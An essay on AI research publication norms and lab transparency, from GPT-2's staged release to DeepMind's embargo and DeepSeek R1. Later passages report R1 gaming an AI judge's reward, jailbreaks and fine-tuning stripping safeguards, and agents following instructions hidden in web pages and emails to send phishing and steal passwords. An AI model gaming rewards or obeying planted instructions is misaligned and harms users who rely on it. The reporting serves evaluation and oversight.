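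Attackers can also make GPT-2's output harder to detect by training the model further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, detection accuracy fell to 76%. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, including jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it soon produced propaganda that mostly matched the intended ideology. In a small first test, the detector built into the fake-news model Grover missed most of this propaganda. But it almost never mislabelled human writing, so even a few flagged posts from the same network could justify suspicion.

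OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found some people discussing misuse, but little technical understanding and no working code. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. OpenAI's warning may therefore have created some of the interest that worried it. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring forums would reveal very little about governments or sophisticated criminals.

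OpenAI's standard contract required partners to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission, but only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited." A university might have hesitated to test a company's model on these terms. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a company blocked a paper for safety reasons, because they can't read the paper.

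### Two students rebuild the model

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how the students, who had never worked on language models, built a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted Grover's published code and collected web pages in roughly the way OpenAI had described. OpenAI's paper gave few details about how it had cleaned its data, so the students made their own choices. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied.

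Researchers outside OpenAI released the weights of a model of GPT-2's full size in August, after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept models of that size from the public for only about six months.

The students had tried several times to ask OpenAI about the details, without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI struggled to learn what the replicators were doing. Solaiman and colleagues write that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts," and recommend better communication between laboratories. If two groups are each deciding whether to release the same thing, neither can judge the effect of waiting without knowing what the other will do.

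### What the delay bought

Many academic language researchers disliked the decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. If the model was nothing special, the delay seems pointless, but researchers also lost little by waiting. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a defender of OpenAI replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

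The Brown group had a better objection. They argued that delaying the release only worked if the model was hard to rebuild, which it wasn't, and that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Withholding the model would then hurt defenders more than attackers. Grover's developers had made the same argument about detection.

OpenAI's tests partly undermine the argument that defenders needed the model's weights to detect its text. A detector based on RoBERTa, which isn't built to generate text, did better than one based on a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. Detectors trained on smaller models' text did worse on the large model's text, so defenders needed samples from the large model, but OpenAI had been publishing those since May. However, samples don't help much against an attacker who retrains the model, and defenders need the weights to study that kind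 of attack.

It's hard to credit the delay with preventing any harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse before the full release, but this could mean that the precautions worked, that the misuse was hidden, or that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. The last seems most likely for ordinary spammers, because getting consistently convincing text from the model took so much effort.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive now calls the company's nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" (Altman, 2026). But he also credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems so that society can adapt to each one. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells those systems. Still, a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small, and the staged release had few drawbacks and produced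 useful studies.

No result seems to have changed the release schedule, which was a weakness of the experiment. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or actual misuse could alter its plans. It then learned that extremists could adapt the model and that detection wasn't reliable enough, but released the full model anyway. By then other groups had released larger models, so withholding it would have achieved little. OpenAI said it continued in stages to give others an example of a complete staged release.

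Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, warned in 2024 against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, partly because nobody knows how severe they will be (quoted in Willison, 2024). But he stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread and abilities of AI systems more systematically. Such monitoring would have been useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous.

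A leak cut short one later staged release. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's computers, and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the first release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Falling training costs can also undercut a delay, but more slowly. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that by May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for $20.

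A staged release could do more for institutional oversight if the developer didn't choose its own testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access to the next model if they reported unflattering results. The board would also need a say in when the next stage begins, or the developer could still ignore what the testers found.

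### What conferences ask of researchers

OpenAI wanted GPT-2 to start a wider discussion of publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what researchers publish, when and in what detail. In June 2019 it began a project on these norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. Some members tried out early versions of the project's ideas. Salesforce, for example, used them when deciding whether to publish a text generator called CTRL, which it then published.

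Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations for three groups.

- Researchers should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work.
- Research managers should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review, and set up a separate process for reviewing papers by risk.

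The Partnership on AI asks researchers to report what their work contributes, why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it used. For example, someone who publishes a method for altering video might mention film effects as a legitimate use, warn about sexual deepfakes, and point to ways of detecting altered images. The Partnership expects more from researchers whose contribution is larger.

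These recommendations are voluntary. The Partnership found that researchers disagreed about whether they were responsible for the consequences of their work, and that some who felt responsible didn't know what to do. It also listed ways its advice could backfire, such as by creating a false sense of security.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, can reject papers, so its rules carry more weight. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. The next year it introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and, according to its guidelines, rejects papers without it before they reach reviewers. It does not require a section on broader impacts, but it asks authors to consider possible harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper.

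The conference's code of ethics goes further than the checklist. Under it, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct, and those who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. But authors should also supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and when they release code and weights, they should make what outsiders need for scrutiny accessible. Both instructions are sensible, but they conflict when a model is dangerous, and the code of ethics doesn't rank them.

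NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication, bar its authors from future conferences and inform their employers, but it rarely goes that far. Although the program committee may reject a paper for gross violations of the code, NeurIPS says this is rare and that in past cases it invited authors to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label papers sent for ethics review, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects researchers from unfair suspicion, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often the reviews change anything.

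Other conferences have copied the approach. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major language-technology conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reviewers in 2026 can tick a box to flag an ethical concern, which the program chairs then investigate. The norm has clearly changed what organisers ask for, but the evidence that it has changed research is much weaker, because a completed checklist doesn't show whether the authors ran a different experiment or withheld a model.

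A more basic limitation is that a company can avoid the conferences' rules by not submitting a paper. The Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review entirely. Frontier developers now announce their main models in self-published reports, so no program committee can ask them for a checklist.

### What laboratories decided to keep back

Before GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future." It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

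OpenAI's charter predicts that safety and security concerns will reduce the company's publishing. This is one company's forecast, so nobody can enforce it, and OpenAI could publish everything or almost nothing without violating it. The forecast had some influence on what OpenAI did, or at least on how it explained itself, since the company quoted the passage when it withheld the full GPT-2 model.

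The prediction came true most visibly in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, design, training data, training method and computing power. OpenAI withheld the weights of both models, but in 2019 it had given GPT-2's size and explained how it worked.

OpenAI gave two reasons, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. The Charter had predicted only the second. Both support withholding the details, so readers can't tell how much each mattered, or whether OpenAI would have published the details if they had been harmless but commercially valuable.

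Competition can also be a reason to publish. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in the Musk v. Altman lawsuit. OpenAI didn't release another open-weight language model until August 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

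The GPT-4 report still gave the finished system's scores on many exams and included a long system card on its risks, with results from outside experts who had tried to make it misbehave. A regulator could learn more about dangerous abilities from this report than from the GPT-2 paper. But outsiders couldn't verify some of the results. If exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, for example, its scores would overstate its ability. OpenAI checked for this and reported what it found, but nobody without the training data could repeat the check.

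No organisation adopted the report as a standard, and no rule required or forbade its omissions, but other companies made similar choices. Two months later, Google's technical report on PaLM 2 omitted the model's size and details of its design. Google may not have been following OpenAI, since both companies were selling language models and had the same reasons to withhold this information.

OpenAI's current principles don't settle how much it will publish. In the 2026 statement, Altman promises to explain when, how and why the company's operating principles change, and says OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny," but he does not commit to publishing research methods. He also says that key decisions about AI should not be left to laboratories alone. Involving others in those decisions would be easier if outsiders knew more about what laboratories were building.

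Anthropic gave a different reason for secrecy. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same month as the GPT-4 report, it said that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. In 2019, OpenAI worried that someone would misuse GPT-2, so better detectors or a more alert public might eventually have made release safe. Anthropic is worried about the pace of the whole field, which better detectors wouldn't slow.

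The policy is hard to apply to work that advances both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and also easier to sell. Anthropic decides whether to treat such work as safety or capability research, and no outsider enforces the decision.

Some evidence suggests that the concern affected Anthropic's behaviour. The company says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and offered it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It probably lost customers by waiting. Withholding methods does less commercial harm because it also keeps them from competitors, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to do it even if it weren't worried about the pace of AI.

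## Google DeepMind's limits on its own papers

Google DeepMind had more to withhold than OpenAI or Anthropic because it published so much more. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted generative-AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each among its authors' employers. Google, including DeepMind, had 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. Google's share was nearly two-thirds of the total for the five companies studied. A change in DeepMind's rules could therefore affect much of what outsiders learn from corporate AI research.

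### What researchers told the Financial Times

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company's embargo was meant to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The Financial Times published its story on 1 April 2025.

DeepMind began requiring researchers to get several approvals before publishing, in addition to the six-month wait for "strategic" generative-AI papers. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the account of three former scientists, who said DeepMind was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or show where Gemini, Google's main family of models, was weaker than rivals such as GPT-4.

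According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some such papers altogether. DeepMind also sometimes blocked papers revealing vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, because it didn't want to appear "hostile."

ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Teams working on commercial Gemini products have since had better access to resources than research teams. Some scientists left because of the publishing limits, and one called a ban on publishing "a career killer."

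DeepMind defended the new rules as a balance between research and its strategic and competitive interests. It also said it shares hundreds of papers a year and takes part in major AI events, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. A short news summary, *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*, adds that DeepMind has a responsible-disclosure policy for security findings, which usually means letting a system's owner fix a flaw before publishing it.

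The scientists' complaints and the company's reply could both be accurate. A hypothetical laboratory that writes 500 papers in a year and blocks ten still publishes 490, but a regulator might have learned more from the ten than from the rest. However, seven people's experiences can't show how many papers DeepMind delayed or blocked, and those who left over the rules may remember them as stricter than they were.

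### Late methods and missing results

An embargo on capability methods mostly hurts DeepMind's rivals. Regulators get less warning of what is coming, but they can still ask DeepMind about the models it already has. In Armstrong and colleagues' models of an AI race, the delay could even make the leader safer, because it preserves the lead that allows it to take precautions.

The delay is worse for outsiders when the method itself creates a safety problem, because customers may use the resulting models for months before academics can study the method. Several newer models can also come out during an embargo. In September 2026 Fortune reported that Google had released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days. If DeepMind had held back a paper about the first for six months, the paper would have appeared after the fourth was released.

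DeepMind kept publishing safety research, including a paper on AGI safety in April 2025 that came out within a week of the Financial Times story. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, had no obvious commercial reason to praise DeepMind, but in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), he commended its honesty about how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend. However, the paper is mainly about the dangers of future systems, so publishing it didn't require DeepMind to admit that Gemini had done badly at anything.

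Withholding unflattering results is worse for oversight than delaying methods, because it can mislead people even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company runs 20 studies comparing the safety of its model with a rival's, and its model does better in ten and worse in ten. If the company publishes all ten favourable studies but only two of the unfavourable ones, 83% of the published studies favour its model, when the true figure is 50%. An embargo that applied equally to all 20 wouldn't have this effect, since readers would eventually see everything.

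If companies listed important safety tests in a register before running them, outsiders could see which tests never led to a published result and ask why.

Outsiders lose less from a blocked paper if they can redo the work themselves. Google and OpenAI both sell access to their models, so a university can compare the two on a public test for a modest sum, but it can't repeat a study that used Gemini's training data, its weights or records of how customers use it. The published accounts of the blocked papers don't make clear which kind of study they reported.

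Blocking papers about weaknesses in other companies' models does a different kind of harm, because the public loses findings from some of the people best placed to make them. Scientists at a rival laboratory have the skill, computing power and motive to find faults in OpenAI's models. They also have a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to publish enough detail for others to check their claims. The risk of helping attackers justifies delaying a paper until the flaw is fixed, but a company that blocks the paper to avoid seeming hostile leaves the public uninformed even after the fix.

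### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is good evidence against the view that DeepMind's rules make rivals wait for its methods without delaying its safety information.

Google released the model as a "preview" and said it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins," but didn't publish a model card, so the favourable test results came out before the safety results. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the missing model card as an apparent violation of promises made to the US government and at international summits.

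A simplified six-page model card followed three weeks later. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome." In May Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model family fully available. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the preview.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking its word. PauseAI, a campaign group, published the letter. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, took part in the testing. The lawmakers complained that the model card lacked any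 real detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks," some by the institute and other outside testers.

The dispute is largely about when a company has to report. Google tied its full report to the final version, while the lawmakers wanted it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. The lawmakers seem right in principle, because people who use a preview are exposed to its risks. A developer may change the model before final release, so a full report on the preview could soon be out of date, but a company could publish a short report on the first day of the preview and update it later.

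Google gave the public one new fact in its answer, that the British institute had been involved. It didn't say when the institute tested the model, what it looked for or what it found. Knowing that a test took place is of limited use to someone deciding whether the model is safe enough. The lawmakers had asked Google to name every government agency and independent tester involved in each release, and to give exact testing dates.

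The embargo probably didn't cause the delay, since a model card isn't a research paper. That makes the delay more worrying, because Google was slow to publish safety information about one of its most important products even when no embargo applied. Other companies also disclosed little that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model." That description was reasonable, since OpenAI had stronger models at the time, but it meant the company itself decided which of its models needed a report.

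### DeepMind in 2026

It isn't clear whether the embargo still applied in 2026, but the commercial pressure behind it had probably grown. In August Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations from California and reports directly to Google's chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

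By then Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and engineers described the company as trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Falling behind may change what a company wants to hide. Its methods are less useful to rivals, but more of its comparisons with them are likely to be unflattering, and overseers most need to see those results.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the startup Iris.ai, warned in 2025 that under the new rules DeepMind was unlikely to release projects as important as AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some moved to Gemini, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had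 left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the science team, said its strategy "has evolved" from single scientific problems towards Gemini-based systems that help scientists.

Abildgaard's prediction looks too pessimistic so far. In September 2026 DeepMind published predictions of the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome. In October Google offered up to 200 European researchers direct access to five scientific AI systems, including the latest AlphaFold, and $3 million of cloud computing credit between them. But this access is narrower than publication because Google chooses who gets it, and Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026) notes that Google hadn't said how it would choose. These systems may be very useful to biologists and weather forecasters, but a regulator can learn almost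 nothing from them about Gemini's safety.

A dispute over employment contracts may matter more for oversight, since outsiders learned about the blocked papers only through scientists who talked to a journalist. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had just resigned over Google's military work, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for whistleblowing. Some current staff in Britain then found the same clause in their contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it.

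On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said Google had also removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts, but existing contracts stayed the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already voids such clauses where they would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but the disclosure must tend to show something like a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A scientist who reveals that the company withheld a study in which Gemini lost to GPT-4 might not be protected.

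### Are other companies publishing less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores companies on how much they disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays people who prepare its data. Since 2024 the researchers have asked each company for a report on its main model, and in 2025 they gathered the information themselves for companies that didn't send one. The figures below come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

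| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Not applicable |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 74% |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 30% |

The fall of 17 points in the last year overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter, so a company could lose points while disclosing the same things in both years. They also included four companies for the first time, and these scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 mean would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

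The nine companies that appeared in both years give a better comparison, though the change in indicators affects them too. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Google, Amazon, Anthropic and AI21 Labs each fell by less than 10, while IBM and Writer rose. All nine had prepared reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025. Several large developers do seem to have become less transparent, but the industry as a whole doesn't. IBM got 95, the highest score of any company so far, which suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete at the frontier as OpenAI and Google do, so secrecy may be worth less to it.

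Google wrote its own report on Gemini 2.5, the same family of models that the British lawmakers had complained about. It scored nothing on basic information about the model, such as its size and design, and neither did Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI had withheld the same kind of detail from its GPT-4 report. These details help competitors more than they help regulators, yet the index combines them in one total with information that regulators badly need. A low total therefore doesn't show how much harder a company is to oversee. Nor can the index detect a study that a company ran and never published. (One of its authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, disclose.)

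Paper counts bear more directly on the Financial Times' allegations. Strauss and colleagues compared the number of papers from the five companies and six American universities, using a public research database and the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They found some evidence of a broad decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, but also point to its change from a pure research laboratory to one responsible for a product.

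The fall fits the scientists' account, but a count of published papers can't show whether managers blocked papers or the team was too busy with Gemini to write them. Strauss and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, so either company would appear to publish less if it moved its findings from papers into system cards. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and their data end in March 2025, just before the Financial Times published its story.

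What companies write about may matter more than how many papers they publish. The study also identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies. After adjusting for shared authorship, such papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't neglecting safety in general. But most of their safety work concerned training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. The companies had eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities.

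This gap is serious because the companies hold the records of how their products behave in use. Outsiders can study a training method on a small model of their own, but they can't observe millions of private conversations. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, since universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the same subjects, perhaps partly because they couldn't get the records either. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some. They propose giving approved researchers access to usage records, with legal protection for companies that share them.

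New laboratories could in principle replace some of the research that large companies no longer publish. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs," research companies founded over two years that had raised a combined $23 billion. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

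The count depends on what qualifies as a neolab. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40, with $40 billion raised over three years. The Economist's figure also describes a single moment, so it can't show whether new laboratories are becoming more or less open. Publishing code is a weak test of openness, because a demonstration might be a small side project that reveals nothing about the laboratory's main work, and a laboratory with no public code might have published detailed papers.

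Still, research output matters more for oversight at a neolab than at Google, because most neolabs have no product for outsiders to test. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has raised about $8 billion and says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." If it sells nothing before it builds one, outsiders will have no earlier model to examine and will depend on what the company chooses to publish or show them.

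## DeepSeek and Meta: publishing methods and weights

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and published a paper explaining how it trained the model. Google and OpenAI keep the weights and training methods of their main models private. By September people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

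On 17 September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek also put a longer text online, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with details of its costs and safety tests.

### A method that others could copy

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had already trained to predict text, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. The first result was an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it on questions whose answers a computer could check, without giving it worked examples to imitate. Training repeated four steps.

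1. The model answers a question 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks the final answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for having the right layout.)
3. The program compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group by computing an "advantage," *A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation).
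4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

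On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Other laboratories could copy this method because it needs few resources. They don't have to pay people to write examples of reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually also trains a second network, about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average score instead, which saves computing power. DeepSeek also published many of the settings that other laboratories would otherwise have to find by trial and error, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps.

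The training was cheap too. DeepSeek reports using 147,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the data it made for them, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This isn't the full cost of building R1 from scratch, because it excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model and the roughly $6 million spent on V3-Base. But it is close to what a competitor with a good base model would pay to add the reasoning.

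Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replication attempts suggest the method works about as described. Those laboratories reproduced the method but not R1 itself. DeepSeek described the kinds of questions it used, including 26,000 in mathematics, but didn't release its training data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who wasn't a referee, said that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

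DeepSeek made copying even easier by training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had put together for R1, and releasing their weights. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-2.

This is the regulatory problem that Bostrom and others worried about when they considered openness and racing. A government that had been watching a few companies develop reasoning models now had to consider any company with a base model and a few hundred thousand dollars. But the paper also contained warnings useful to anyone copying the method. When DeepSeek used a second AI model to judge how helpful R1's answers were, R1 learned to give answers that the second model scored highly, and its reward rose while its performance on coding problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used that kind of reward only in the last 400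 steps of training. Without the warning, competitors using the method might have discovered the problem later or missed it.

### What peer review added

Scientific American reports that, in response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. These changes matter more to overseers than to competitors. The paper's supplementary material also disclosed the model's cost for the first time.

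R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, used those examples to get a language model to rewrite more, and trained on the result. It also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, although this slightly reduced performance in a test on a smaller model. As a result, R1 says "I" more often than R1-Zero does. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects the company's engineering choices. That matters to anyone who monitors R1 by reading its chain of thought, and they couldn't easily have worked it out from the weights.

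Peer review also let outsiders ask DeepSeek about an accusation. Media reports in January had suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models generated. But it said that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. Sun found the denial as convincing as one could expect from any publication. Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure, but the replications suggested that DeepSeek wouldn't have needed OpenAI's outputs.

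That conclusion seems right, but it concerns what was possible rather than what happened. Referees can ask a company what is in its data, but they can't inspect the data unless the company lets them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, was pleased with how much DeepSeek had revealed. He said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand," so others could verify and improve the algorithms. However, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a site run by Nature's publisher, criticizes the paper for limited safety evaluations and possible contamination of the training data. It calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

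The timing of the review was a larger weakness than anything in the paper. Nature published the reviewed version eight months after DeepSeek released the weights, and some of the safety comparisons use results that DeepSeek collected in April, after the release. If a referee had found a serious danger, DeepSeek could have corrected the paper, but it could not have fixed the millions of copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

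### Safety scores with and without a filter

DeepSeek's own safety tests show why it matters whether people use a model through a company's website or run it themselves. On its website, DeepSeek adds a filter to R1 that checks users' prompts for risky keywords, sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model for review, and withdraws answers that break the rules. A downloaded copy of R1 doesn't come with this filter.

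DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm. It used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and reports that, in a sample, GPT-4o agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time. "Refusals" in this table includes answers that the filter withdrew.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
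| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0% | 50.4% |

With the filter, R1 looks slightly safer than Claude, but without it R1 gives more than twice as many unsafe answers as Claude. The filtered figure is a fair comparison between websites, because the other companies' scores include whatever filters they use. But overseers of an open-weight model need the unfiltered figure, because an attacker won't install a filter. DeepSeek published both figures and recommends that companies running R1 add a similar filter.

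The unfiltered figure might still understate the risk from a determined attacker. DeepSeek warns that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also warns that further training could undo the model's built-in protections. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the risks of its own models, and notes that Chinese firms had been less forthcoming about safety than American ones.

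The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reports two large differences in security.

- When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
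- Some AI agents read web pages or emails while doing a task, and attackers can hide instructions there. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

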